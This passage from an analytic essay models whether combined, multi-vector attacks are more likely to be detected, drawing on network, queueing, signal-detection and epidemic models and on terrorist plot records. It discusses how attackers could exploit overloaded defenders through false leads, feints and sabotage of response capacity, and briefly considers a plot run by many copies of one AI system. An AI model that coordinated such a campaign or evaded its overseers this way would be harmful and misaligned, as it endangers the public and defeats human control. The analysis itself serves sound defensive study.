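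In the model in *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006), members of a criminal organisation cooperate better if they hold incriminating information about one another, because each can then punish the other for shirking. Keeping members apart gives up this benefit, but linking them exposes them to more risk. If the authorities catch Bob, who knows about Ann, they catch Ann too. In one example, linking Ann to Bob brings the organisation a benefit of 1, losing a member is a loss of 2, and each has a 1 in 4 chance of being found independently. The link adds a loss only when the authorities find Bob and would otherwise have missed Ann, so the expected loss is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8. This is less than the benefit, so the organisation should accept the link. When all the members run similar risks, the best structure is either no exchange of information or isolated pairs. When the risks differ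 a lot, the best structure is a hierarchy around the one or two people whom the authorities are least likely to find.

A campaign with several vectors is hard to organize as isolated pairs of people. The laboratory worker and the hacker have little reason to know each other until someone has to set a date, and the contact needed to set it connects their pairs.

In real networks, linkage can rise suddenly. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) simulates what happens when each captured member leads to the capture of each of their contacts with a fixed probability, and so on through the network. The networks behind the September 2001 attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings hold up well while that probability is below about 20 per cent, but deteriorate rapidly above it. The average member of the 2001 network had about five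 contacts, so at 20 per cent each capture leads to roughly one more, which is about the point where a chain of captures can sustain itself. (This 20 per cent applies to a single contact, so it isn't comparable with the 45 per cent, which applies to a whole campaign.) A French resistance network from the Second World War, built from small cells, copes better with intermediate risks but communicates less efficiently.

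Gutfraind adds that the later security regime would probably have stopped the 2001 attacks, because the authorities had already captured some members but did not question them in time to find the others. However, Gutfraind built both terrorist networks from press reports of successful attacks, so the networks may include too few of the connections that get plotters caught.

Raising linkage may not always help defenders, because attackers rearrange themselves in response, and the models disagree about how. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model in which a planner designs the network to balance secrecy against the flow of information. If catching one member exposes nearly all of that member's direct contacts, the best design is a star, with everyone connected only to the centre. If it exposes few of them, the best design connects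 everyone to everyone. In *Criminal Network Formation and Optimal Detection Policy*, by contrast, criminals choose their own links, and a full cascade of detection produces a network at least as dense as a partial one does. One plausible reason is that a criminal whom any arrest would expose anyway loses little by adding another link. A stronger cascade can also leave society worse off. Gutfraind's results allow for both patterns. When efficiency is weighted slightly more than resilience, a high enough risk of cascades makes it best to give up on resilience and connect everyone.

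None of these models quite fits a plot by many copies of one AI system. Dividing the copies into cells would protect them poorly, because one copy's misbehaviour is evidence about all the others. In principle, that puts q close to 100 per cent. But q also depends on whether discovery leads people to stop the campaign, and in *AI 2027* the committee voted to carry on using the AI.

### Acts that are not independent

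The first formula applies only when each act carries its own separate risk, which is not the case if plotters use the same act for several vectors. Suppose the city group buys equipment for all three vectors from one supplier and pays from one account, so the three vectors share 2 of their 8 acts. This cuts the campaign from 24 acts to 20 and the chance of any discovery from 71 per cent to 64. But the discovery of either shared act exposes all three vectors. Even if nothing else connects them, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 96 per cent to 89.

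Correlation of this sort therefore helps an attacker who needs every vector, because it raises the chance that all three go unnoticed from 29 per cent to 36, but it hurts one who wants backups, because the vectors are more likely to fail together. In the extreme case, where defenders find all three vectors or none, the whole campaign runs the same 34 per cent risk as a single vector, and the extra vectors provide no backup.

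Discoveries are also correlated because some attackers are better at avoiding them than others. Suppose half of all attackers have a p of 1 per cent and half a p of 9 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but defenders now discover only 56 per cent of three-vector campaigns instead of 71. Of the campaigns that escape notice, 88 per cent belong to the half with the lower p. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, reach a similar result for biological attacks. In their model, an actor has to pass a chain of independent steps, and more powerful actors are likelier to pass each one. A successful attack would most likely come from a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Added steps therefore filter out mainly the less capable attackers.

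If an attacker has only a limited amount of care to divide among vectors, however, p rises with the number of vectors. Inkstick's *The Madmen and the Bomb* quotes Michael Levi, who has written on nuclear terrorism, on groups that must make sacrifices in one part of a plot to improve their chances in another. Levi argues that a defence which "squeezes them from every side" makes evasion much harder. If running three vectors raised p from 5 per cent to 7, the chance of discovery would be 82 per cent, and combining them would become a mistake once linkage reached about 34 per cent.

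Such numbers can be very uncertain. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reviews attempts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear terrorism, many of which multiply the probabilities of successive steps. The estimates it cites range from one in three billion a year to more than one in two. One well-known model puts the yearly chance that a group tries to buy nuclear material on the black market at 30 per cent and its chance of success at 20 per cent. The model's evidence is that two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, tried this, though neither obtained any material.

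Their more basic objection is that attackers, unlike reactor valves, adapt to what they learn, so they have no fixed failure rate. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, and terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians. An analyst who enters a fixed probability for each step has already assumed what the attacker will do. The objection also applies to p and q, since an attacker who learns that purchases attract attention will change how it buys.

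Downes and Hobbs still think such models are useful for organising thought and finding where experts disagree. The linkage threshold is useful in the same way. It shows that two people arguing about combined attacks should first compare their guesses for q, though it can't predict whether a particular campaign will succeed.

### Pooling weak signals

Most traces are faint in practice, but the models so far have treated each act as either noticed or not. Statisticians measure how unusual a reading is in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of its random fluctuations. Suppose a laboratory supplier, a hospital's network team and a social media company each have a reading 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone produces one that high about once in 15 readings, so probably none of the three would act on it.

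Extra vectors can give an attacker away even when no single trace is worth investigating. If three vectors each produce a signal 1.5 standard deviations above normal, a defender who adds the signals gets 4.5. If the signals are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is only √3, or about 1.73. The combined signal is therefore 4.5/1.73, or about 2.6, standard deviations above normal, a level that chance alone would produce about once in 210 readings.

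Combining the readings works only if one body sees all three and knows that they belong together. If that body adds up nine streams of data, six of which contain only noise, the total is 4.5/√9, and the evidence falls back to 1.5. With a hundred streams it is 0.45, too low to distinguish the campaign from noise.

The alternative is to try every combination. A hundred streams contain 161,700 possible sets of three, and about 760 of them would look at least as suspicious as the real one by chance. Somebody has to check each of these false alarms, which uses up limited response capacity.

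*Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives an example on a larger scale. Police try to find plotters among a billion people by looking for pairs who were at the same hotel on two different days. Everyone visits a hotel one day in 100, choosing at random among 100,000 hotels, and the records cover 1,000 days. Two given people are in the same hotel on a given day with probability one in a billion, but there are so many pairs of people and pairs of days that about 250,000 innocent pairs match. If there are also ten real pairs of plotters, the police must search through all the innocent pairs to find them.

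One of the book's exercises requires three shared days instead of two, which cuts the expected number of innocent matches from 250,000 to less than one. This supports the exposure argument, since a campaign that needs three meetings is far easier to pick out than one that needs two. But the calculation assumes that people choose hotels at random, and they don't. Married couples and sales teams travel together, so they would fill the list of matches.

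Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, think that critics of such searches assume too simple a system, one that examines each person separately, answers yes or no, and looks only once. An editorial they quote calculates that a 99 per cent accurate system looking for 1,000 terrorists in the United States would also accuse 2.8 million innocent people. A better system would use the connections between people, rank each person by suspicion, and collect more data only about those near the top. Jensen and colleagues report that these changes greatly improved accuracy in a simulation, though they describe their model as extremely simple and the systems as hypothetical.

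Searching in stages also helps with the hundred streams. If police already know that the laboratory supplier's reading is part of a plot, they only need to look for the other two readings. There are 4,851 possible pairs, and about 80 would look suspicious enough by chance, compared with 760 sets of three when police search for all three readings at once. A first solid discovery therefore makes the rest of the plot easier to find, even when the plotters share no supplier and have never met.

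Without such a lead, no method can find a few signals if they are fainter than a certain mathematical limit. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this limit for independent streams. Two of their motivating examples are covert radio communications and the early stage of a biological attack, when a few districts have slightly more cases of some symptom but none has an alarming number.

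Their method develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist who was proud of getting 11 significant results out of 250 tests. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone should have given 12.5. *Higher criticism* makes this comparison at many levels. At each level α, it takes the fraction of n streams that look significant, subtracts α, and divides by the random fluctuation to be expected:

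√n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The score is the largest value over all the levels. Donoho and Jin prove that the best threshold for detecting weak signals is twice the signal's strength. In one of their simulations, 1,000 streams out of a million carry a signal of about 2 standard deviations. Above about 2 standard deviations, these are hard to detect because about 21,000 streams without a signal are also in that range. Above about 4, chance supplies about 23 streams and the signals add about 21 more, so the excess is clear.

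The limit depends on how rare the signals are and how strong. Write the fraction of streams that carry a signal as n^−β, and the strength of each signal as √(2r log n), using natural logarithms. As n grows, detection is possible only if r exceeds

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

Every method fails below this boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it, even when the number and strength of the signals aren't known in advance. Fisher's method, a classical way of pooling the evidence from every stream, fails throughout this range for the same reason that adding up a hundred streams failed.

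A single campaign leaves few traces among many records, so the second line applies. An equivalent condition is that each of m signals must be stronger than √(2 log n) − √(2 log m) standard deviations. Among a million records, the 8 acts of a one-vector attacker would each need to stand out by about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with about 2.7 for the 24 acts of a three-vector attacker. Combining vectors therefore makes slightly fainter traces detectable, although the theory is only a rough guide when the signals are so few.

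In this range, higher criticism also has no advantage, in the limit of large n, over checking only the most extreme record. It does better once the number of signals exceeds the fourth root of n, or about 32 in a million records. It is therefore better suited to detecting an outbreak that has reached many districts than a plot that has left two dozen traces.

Even a successful detection may be hard to use. Donoho and Jin identify a region between undetectable and identifiable signals where an analyst can tell that signals are present but not which streams carry them. A health agency might still issue a general alert on that basis, but a detective could not identify a suspect.

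Real records also rise and fall together, at holidays for example, which breaks the assumption of independent streams. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later work on correlated noise. The number of streams is another obstacle. Donoho and Jin calculate a case that works out to 100,000 signals of about 1.5 standard deviations among ten billion streams. These signals are detectable in theory, but the expected score is 2.29, below the 2.50 they give as the benchmark for pure noise. They also leave open whether their examples, including the biological attack, are credible uses of the method.

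## Models of overloaded defenders: when warnings outrun the response

In the exposure models, the chance that someone notices an act doesn't depend on how busy the defenders are. But real investigators have limited time, and a detective who is following one suspect isn't looking for another group. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this kind of shortage, and Kaplan (2010) applied it to undercover work against terrorists in *Terror Queues*.

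Kaplan treats plots as customers in a queue, undercover agents as servers, and arrests as the service. Because the plots are hidden, agents have to find them first. Some agents can therefore be idle while plots are still waiting to be found, which rarely happens in an ordinary queue.

### How the terror queue works

The model follows each plot until it ends in an attack or an arrest:

1. New plots begin at a rate of α a year.
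2. Each undetected plot matures into an attack at a rate of μ a year, so preparation takes 1/μ years on average. With X undetected plots, μX attacks succeed each year.
3. There are f agents. Y of them are busy, each with one plot that they have already found, and the other f − Y are free to search. Each free agent finds each undetected plot at a rate of δ a year, so together they find δX(f − Y) plots a year.
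4. A busy agent needs 1/ρ years on average to stop a plot, then goes back to searching. The agents therefore stop ρY plots a year.

Eventually X and Y settle at levels where as many plots enter each stage as leave it:

α = μX + δX(f − Y)

δX(f − Y) = ρY

In Kaplan's example, 100 new plots begin each year (α = 100) and take a year to prepare on average (μ = 1). There are f = 30 agents, the detection rate is δ = 0.1, and it takes three months to get from discovery to arrest (ρ = 4). The equations give 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents. The 15 free agents find 0.1 × 40 × 15 = 60 plots a year, and the 15 busy agents stop 4 × 15 = 60. So of the 100 plots each year, 60 fail and 40 succeed.

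Fifteen free agents, each with a detection rate of 0.1 a year, find any one plot at a combined rate of 1.5 a year, while it matures at a rate of 1 a year. The chance that they find it before it matures is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 1), again 60 per cent. Other plots affect this chance only by keeping agents busy.

### More plots and more agents

Only the top row of this table comes from Kaplan. The other rows come from solving the same equations with different inputs, and the row on false leads uses his extension of the model.

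| Change to the example | Share of plots stopped | Plots stopped a year | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 200 plots a year | 44% | 88 | 112 |
| 400 plots a year | 26% | 106 | 294 |
| 60 agents | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 200 plots a year and 60 agents | 71% | 142 | 58 |
| Preparation takes three months | 35% | 35 | 65 |
| Stopping a detected plot takes six months | 44% | 44 | 56 |
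| False leads occupy half the agents who are not on real plots | 48% | 48 | 52 |

When the number of plots doubles to 200 a year, only about 8 agents are free, and the share of plots stopped falls from 60 per cent to 44. The number stopped still rises from 60 to 88, because the free agents have more plots to find. At 400 plots a year, agents stop 106, or 26 per cent. They can never stop more than ρf = 120 a year, the number 30 agents could stop if they never had to search.

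So saturation lowers the average plot's chance of being caught, but it doesn't reduce the number of plots that agents catch. Four hundred unconnected groups would all benefit from the better odds. An attacker whose whole campaign would unravel after any one discovery would benefit much less. If the extra 100 plots all belonged to such an attacker, agents would catch about 44 of them a year.

A campaign with three vectors is also too small to saturate these agents by itself. If the group in the coastal city adds three plots to the usual 100, the chance of each being caught falls only from 60 per cent to 59.5 per cent. All three escape about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single plot.

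The group does better if the agents are already fully occupied with other people's plots. With 400 unrelated plots a year, all three of its vectors escape about 40 per cent of the time, as often as a single plot does in the original example. *Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same conclusion when terrorists and the government both plan ahead: terrorists benefit from busy agents, because an agent who is stopping one plot can't detect another. Investigating one group makes the others harder to detect, provided that its members can't lead the agents to them. How much an attacker gains by sacrificing one part of a campaign therefore depends on whether that part can lead agents to the rest, as it did in the exposure models.

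An agency can also use its caseload to estimate how many plots it hasn't detected. In Kaplan's example, every two additional busy agents imply about one more undetected plot, so an unusually busy month is itself a warning. This method stops working once every agent is busy, because the caseload can't rise any further, however many plots remain hidden.

Hiring more agents raises the share stopped, but by less each time, and no number of agents would raise it to 100 per cent. Doubling the force from 30 agents to 60 raises the share from 60 per cent to 80, and doubling the force again raises it to 91. IIASA, a research institute in Austria where Kaplan presented the work in 2013, reported a similar result for the FBI, where doubling the number of agents would raise detection from 80 per cent to 89.

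Doubling both plots and agents raises the share of plots stopped from 60 to 71 per cent, although the number of agents per plot is unchanged. This happens because any free agent can find any plot, so each plot in the larger system has more agents who might find it. If the agents and plots were instead split between two separate cities, with 30 agents and 100 plots in each, the share would stay at 60 per cent. Kaplan acknowledges that the detection rate might depend on the size of the force and that it is hard to say how without detailed data.

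### Faster and slower preparation

An attacker might also escape detection by being quick. If every group cuts its preparation from a year to three months (μ = 4), agents stop only 35 per cent of plots. Fewer discoveries leave more agents free to search, about 21 instead of 15, which keeps that share from falling further. If a single group hurries while the others take a year, it doesn't face those extra searchers, and agents stop it 27 per cent of the time.

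Combining vectors probably makes a campaign easier to detect, because the campaign takes longer. Kaplan (2011), in *Operations Research and Intelligence Analysis*, describes the critical path method, which project managers use to estimate how long a job will take. Some tasks can run side by side, so the job takes as long as the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. A campaign with three vectors therefore takes as long as its slowest vector, plus any time that coordination adds. If it takes two years instead of one, the chance that agents find any given part rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

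These results assume that a plot runs the same risk of discovery every day. Kaplan later proposed that plotters do more as an attack approaches, which gives agents more chances to notice them. He therefore assumed that the chance of detecting a plot at any moment is proportional to the chance that it turns into an attack at that moment, and found that records of jihadist plots in the United States were consistent with this.

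If he is right, the attacker gains nothing by preparing faster. Preparing four times as fast multiplies both μ and δ by four, so the share stopped stays at 60 per cent. This agrees with the exposure formula, in which the risk depends on the number of acts, not how many days they take.

The evidence for the proportional version is thin. In his slides on the terror queue, Kaplan explains that nobody can pinpoint when a plot begins, probably not even the plotters, so he used court records to estimate the earliest and latest plausible dates. He could do this for 30 plots. Some of the risk of detection probably comes from particular actions, and some builds up over time. Buying a freezer carries much the same risk in March or June, but the longer it stays in the house, the more likely it is that a relative might open it. Moving faster reduces only the risk that builds up over time.

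*Optimal control of a terror queue*, by Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016), examines how many agents a government should pay for as the threat changes. In the model, deploying many agents is sensible against terrorists who are moderately good at mounting attacks. Agents become relatively ineffective against highly efficient terrorists, so the best policy is to deploy relatively few.

### False leads

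Agents in the basic model never waste time on innocent people. Kaplan relaxes this by letting free agents pick up false leads at one rate and drop them at another. While agents are following a false lead, they don't know that it is false, and they can't look for anything else. Mathematically, this has the same effect as reducing δ by the fraction

(rate of dropping false leads) / (rate of dropping them + rate of picking them up)

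If the two rates are equal, half the agents who are not working on real plots are chasing false ones. In the main example, the false plots lower the share of real plots stopped from 60 per cent to 48. Unlike an increase in real plots, they also lower the *number* stopped, from 60 to 48.

This makes false leads much better cover than extra attack vectors. Kaplan writes that terrorists have a clear incentive to spread disinformation for this purpose. But if investigators trace a planted lead back to its source, they gain a real one. False leads that arise from ordinary mistakes give an attacker the same cover without that risk.

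Kaplan illustrates the extension with suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007. On average, 19 attacks a year succeeded and the security services stopped 66, or 78 per cent of the total. The other inputs are assumptions because the real figures are secret. He assumes that Israel had 50 undercover teams and that only a tenth of the suspected plots they closed were real. On average, 37 teams would then be following false leads, 4 would be following real plots, and 9 would be free. If the false leads disappeared and nothing else changed, the same equations show that the security services would stop about 95 per cent of attacks, and between four and five a year would succeed instead of 19.

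The assumption that most leads are false seems conservative compared with American figures. Kaplan cites an official audit in which the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, roughly 87 a day, and found that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism. He estimates the number of real jihadist plots with Little's theorem, which states that the average number of customers in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. With 35 plots in 9.8 years, each lasting 270 days on average, about 2.6 were in progress at any time on average. A campaign that added three more would more than double the number of real plots without noticeably increasing the workload.

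A very large wave of real plots crowds out the false leads. When Kaplan raises the number of plots in the Israeli example from 85 a year to 2,500, about 45 of the 50 teams end up on real plots and only 4 on false ones, because a team that becomes free is now far more likely to run into a real plot first. The teams stop about 715 plots a year instead of 66, but the share they stop falls from 78 per cent to 29. Each alarm is therefore more likely to be real, but more alarms go unanswered.

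Agencies can also overload themselves by collecting more information than their analysts can handle. Feinstein and Kaplan (2011), in *Counterterror intelligence operations and terror attacks*, model an agency that divides its budget between collecting information and analysing it. If it collects too much, a queue forms, and they argue that American agencies have made this mistake. The exposure argument relies on extra vectors producing extra signals, but in such an agency those signals would wait behind the ones already in the queue.

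### A sudden burst

The terror queue describes a steady flow of unrelated plots, so it suits the months of preparation better than the day of the attack. In the main example, after the number of agents or plots changes, the model takes about 0.64 years to move 63 per cent of the way to its new steady state, and almost two years to move 95 per cent. A coordinated strike would be over long before then. Kaplan recommends the model for places where the level of terrorism has been fairly constant and leaves sudden changes to future research.

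Two other assumptions matter for combined attacks. The model has no linkage, meaning that finding one plot never helps agents find another, and this overstates the attacker's chances of success. It also assumes that agents always stop a plot once they have found it, so the lead time is always long enough, which understates those chances.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of AI in security teams, reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest nearly 1,000. Suppose the hospital in the coastal city receives 100 a day and its team can investigate 120. On the day of the attack and the day after, it receives 600 a day. The backlog grows by 480 a day and reaches 960. If the team investigates alerts in the order they arrive, one that arrives on the third morning waits eight days. Once alerts return to 100 a day, the team can reduce the backlog by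 only 20 a day, so clearing it takes 48 days.

In general, when a burst exceeds capacity:

backlog = (arrivals during the burst − capacity) × length of the burst

time to clear it = backlog / (capacity − normal arrivals)

Recovery depends much more on spare capacity than on total capacity. A team that could investigate 200 alerts a day would build up a backlog of 800, not much smaller than 960, but would clear it in eight days. A team that looks efficient because its analysts are almost always busy is therefore the easiest to overload. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that overload from intrusion detection alerts depends on when they arrive, whatever each one means, so managers could forecast heavy periods and bring in more analysts. Forecasting works for patterns that repeat, but an attacker who picks the date has no reason to follow them.

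If the team could recognise the urgent alerts, it could deal with them on the first day and leave the rest. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model an attacker who prevents this by hiding real attacks among many feints, which look the same until someone examines them closely. In their model, risk rises as alerts arrive faster, because each interruption leaves the operator less time for the current alert. Risk is lowest when the operator deliberately ignores some alerts and examines the others properly. Huang and Zhu assumed how accuracy depends on time instead of measuring it in a real control room, so their result supports triage in principle but does not show how much to ignore. The hospital example favours the defender even more, because its analysts never get tired, whereas *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation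 in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, treats falling accuracy during a shift as one of the marks of alert fatigue.

Spreading a fixed number of incidents over several fronts can make it harder for an attacker to saturate any one team. Suppose three teams each have a normal load of 100 incidents a day and a capacity of 120. The burst of 500 extra incidents a day causes a wait of eight days if it is directed at one team, but about two and a half days at each team if it is divided equally among all three. A smaller burst of 60 extra incidents a day would overwhelm a single team, but if it were split three ways, each team would have just enough spare capacity to absorb its share.

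The overload argument works only if the vectors share a bottleneck. Suppose each vector requires five decisions a day that only the mayor is authorized to make, such as whether to close schools or ask for troops, and the mayor's office can make twelve. One or two vectors cause no delay. With three, the office receives fifteen decisions a day and falls three behind every day. After a week, 21 decisions are waiting, almost two days' work, although the teams handling each vector may be coping well. The delay begins only when the third vector is added, which is the sort of effect that advocates of the overload argument have in mind. The mayor can also fix it fairly easily by delegating some of the decisions, such as those about school closures.

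### Attacks on capacity itself

An attacker can also saturate the responders by reducing their capacity, for example by disabling the software in which the hospital team reads its alerts. Suppose this halves the team's capacity from 120 to 60 alerts a day during the two-day burst. The backlog at the end of the burst is only slightly larger, at 1,080 instead of 960, but it then keeps growing by 40 a day because 100 alerts arrive on a normal day. If the software comes back eight days after the burst, the team has 1,400 unread alerts and needs 70 days to clear them.

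Once capacity drops below the normal load, the attacker doesn't need a burst. This team reaches that point when it loses a sixth of its capacity, while the team that can investigate 200 alerts a day would have to lose half.

The terror queue model gives a similar result for the preparation phase. If agents take six months to stop a plot instead of three (ρ = 2), the share stopped falls to 44 per cent, as it does when the number of plots doubles. But doubling the plots raises the number caught from 60 to 88, while slowing the agents lowers it to 44. An attacker who would be ruined by a single discovery would therefore gain far more from sabotaging the investigators than from giving them more to investigate. But sabotage is conspicuous before the attack has begun, because an agency whose case files stop working will look for the cause.

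Lost capacity does the most harm when a backlog creates new incidents. An unread alert doesn't usually produce more alerts, but an untraced infected person infects others. Malmberg and Britton (2020), in *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective*, simulate a region with 100 tracing teams that each need two days per imported case, so they can handle 50 cases a day. A case that arrives when all the teams are busy has a 10 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, compared with 0.001 per cent for a case that a team traces effectively. With 80 arrivals a day, an epidemic is virtually certain, because about 30 cases a day go untraced, according to standard queueing formulas. With 40 arrivals a day, the number untraced falls to about one a week.

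In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) simulate a burst of infections caused by holidaymakers coming home. They add 4,000 undetected infections, nearly all within a week, to a country the size of Germany. Health offices contain the outbreak if they can trace the contacts of 718 new cases a day, but if they can manage only 470, the epidemic accelerates by itself. A single burst of 3,331 infections is manageable, but the system becomes unstable after the second if bursts arrive every six weeks, and after the third if they arrive every three months. Repeating an attack before the defenders have recovered can therefore be as effective as making it larger.

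The difference between 718 and 470 is about a third of the tracing capacity. If the group in the coastal city released a pathogen that the tracers could just contain, and its cyberattack put a third of them out of action, the two attacks together could cause an epidemic that neither would have caused alone. This is the strongest support for the overload argument in any of these models, and it holds even if the defenders aren't confused and the warnings are easy to read. But the outbreak has to be near the tipping point. If there were far fewer infections, the remaining tracers would cope, and if there were far more, the attacker wouldn't need the cyberattack.

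Models differ in how sharp the tipping point is. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) simulates ten million people with 1,000 tests a day. Testing stops the outbreak when each patient would infect just under 2.5 others without testing and quarantine. If that figure is slightly higher, about half the population eventually catches the disease. Delayed tests leave more people infectious in the community, which creates more suspected cases and longer delays, so the outbreak grows faster than exponentially. The paper also finds a similar acceleration in Italy's second wave of COVID-19, when the proportion of positive tests began to rise. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities* finds only a moderate acceleration, and attributes the differences between models to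 their structure and parameters. Limited capacity still does considerable harm in that model, and once infections are widespread, improving tracing helps less than reducing contact between people.

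## Records of terrorist plots: do complex attacks fail more often?

In the exposure models, each preparatory act carries some risk of discovery. Records of terrorist plots allow a rough check of this assumption, because court files often list the acts. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. The plotters were far-right, far-left, Islamist, environmental and other extremists. START counts a plot as successful if the plotters carried out at least part of it. Failures include arrests, cancellations and bombs that did not work.

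| What START measured | Group | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known preparatory acts | 0–2 | 147 | 68% |
| | 3–5 | 64 | 61% |
| | 6–10 | 50 | 54% |
| | More than 10 | 81 | 23.5% |
| Participants | 1 | 205 | 50% |
| | 2–3 | 132 | 61% |
| | 4 or more | 138 | 73% |
| Days of preparation | 0–21 | 60 | 83% |
| | 22–90 | 47 | 66% |
| | 91–120 | 16 | 37.5% |
| | More than 120 | 139 | 60% |

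The rows on preparatory acts support the exposure argument and roughly fit the formula. If 1, 4 and 8 acts are typical of the first three groups, each further act reduces the chance of success by 3 or 4 per cent, a little less than the 5 per cent in the earlier illustration. The same rate would explain the last group if its plots averaged somewhat more than 30 acts. But a third of the plots with two acts or fewer also failed, so much of the failure has little to do with the number of acts. The records also count a dud bomb as a failure, just like an arrest, and a complicated plan has more parts that can break.

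Plots with shorter preparation also succeeded more often. The dip between 91 and 120 days is based on only 16 plots, and merging them with the longer ones gives a success rate of 57 per cent. Most of the decline therefore occurs within the first three months. If risk built up at a steady daily rate, success would keep falling after that, unless people who plan further ahead are also more careful.

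### Which acts get onto the record

START could count only the acts that investigators knew about. Most of these acts appear in indictments, either as charges or as the steps that prosecutors list to prove a conspiracy. A plot may therefore have more acts on record *because* police caught it.

In an extreme case, uneven documentation alone could make complex plots appear to fail more often. Suppose every plot takes 12 acts and half of all plots succeed. If investigators document all 12 acts in the plots they stop but only 2 in the plots that succeed, every plot with many known acts will be a failed one, even though the number of acts had no effect on the outcome.

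The real figures show some signs of this bias. Of the 185 successful plots with a count of acts, 100 have two or fewer known acts. Some of those attacks were surely simple, but others may just be poorly documented. START could count the acts in 342 plots, of which 54 per cent succeeded, and the participants in 475, of which 60 per cent succeeded. If the 342 are all among the 475, the remaining 133 plots succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Successful plots would then be more likely to lack a count of acts, and police presumably never identified some of the attackers. The bias may be weaker for the deadliest attacks, which prompt far bigger investigations than foiled plots do.

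Sometimes the authorities discover a plot before the plotters carry out further preparatory acts. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots against the country between 1993 and 2017. The authorities learned of 61 when the suspects first communicated their intent. They stopped 13 at that stage but let 26 continue until the plotters had laid out a plan or begun to carry it out, in many cases probably to collect evidence for a prosecution. Twelve of the 26 reached the final stage, and in most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons. Each meeting with such an officer to discuss the attack is another preparatory act, but it doesn't increase the risk of discovery because the police already know about the plot.

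A fairer test would use something that doesn't depend on how long anyone investigated, such as the choice of weapon. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, compared jihadist killings in the United States from 1990 to 2014 with unsuccessful plots. Bombs were the intended weapon in 67 per cent of the unsuccessful plots but were involved in only 8 per cent of the killings. (Unless stated otherwise, this and later figures for killings exclude the Beltway snipers, two men who shot people in several states in 2002.) Bombs generally take more preparation than guns, so this difference favours the exposure argument. But the comparison isn't a clean test either, because bombs often fail to explode and undercover officers often provide fake ones.

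Complex plots probably fail more often, since the weapons data and the counts of acts both show this pattern. The drop from 68 to 23.5 per cent is a much less reliable measure of how much complexity reduces a plot's chance of success.

### Why larger groups did better

Plots with four or more people succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for people acting alone. Under the exposure argument, extra participants should make a plot more likely to fail, because they have to meet and any of them may talk.

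START's researchers offer an explanation that they call largely conjecture. If an attack takes about the same number of acts however many people take part, a lone plotter has to perform them all, while a group can share them. Sharing makes no difference in the simple exposure formula, because 12 acts carry the same risk whoever performs them. It helps the group only if the people watching judge individuals instead of acts. One person who performs 12 unusual acts may then look suspicious when four people who perform three each do not. START does not analyze group size and number of acts together, so its figures can't show whether people in larger groups performed fewer acts each.

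Groups may also be more skilled, which would mean fewer failed bombs. Many of the "lone" plotters may also not have been alone. In START's jihadist data, two thirds of the plots involved one person, but only 14 per cent involved true lone wolves, who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people they took for allies. Some of the others mistook an informant for a comrade. Plotters whom START classes as definite or possible lone wolves had some success in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent of all plots (25 of 121). If the 2016 figures count a man surrounded by informants as a single participant, they overstate the risk a plotter takes by working alone.

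The mix of movements in the data may also affect the link between group size and success. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) used the same underlying database but looked only at the far right. Success was associated with fewer preparatory acts, as in the full data, but also with acting alone. A trend in pooled data can disappear or reverse within subgroups that differ in other ways. Environmental extremists account for a quarter of the 504 plots, and if they usually worked in groups and usually succeeded, they could produce much of the link between larger groups and success on their own.

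Such comparisons involve so few cases that one pair of offenders can change whether groups look more or less successful than individuals. Gruenewald and colleagues found that about half of the unsuccessful jihadist plots involved more than one offender. The figure for killings was 42 per cent without the Beltway snipers and 64 per cent with them.

### Attacks on the same day

Deloughery (2013), in *Simultaneous Attacks by Terrorist Organisations*, asked whether terrorists do better when they carry out several attacks at once. The existing databases list each attack separately, so Deloughery counted attacks as simultaneous if the same group carried them out on the same day, in the same country and by the same method. About 25 per cent of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database met this definition, as did 13 per cent of those in ITERATE, a database of attacks with an international element.

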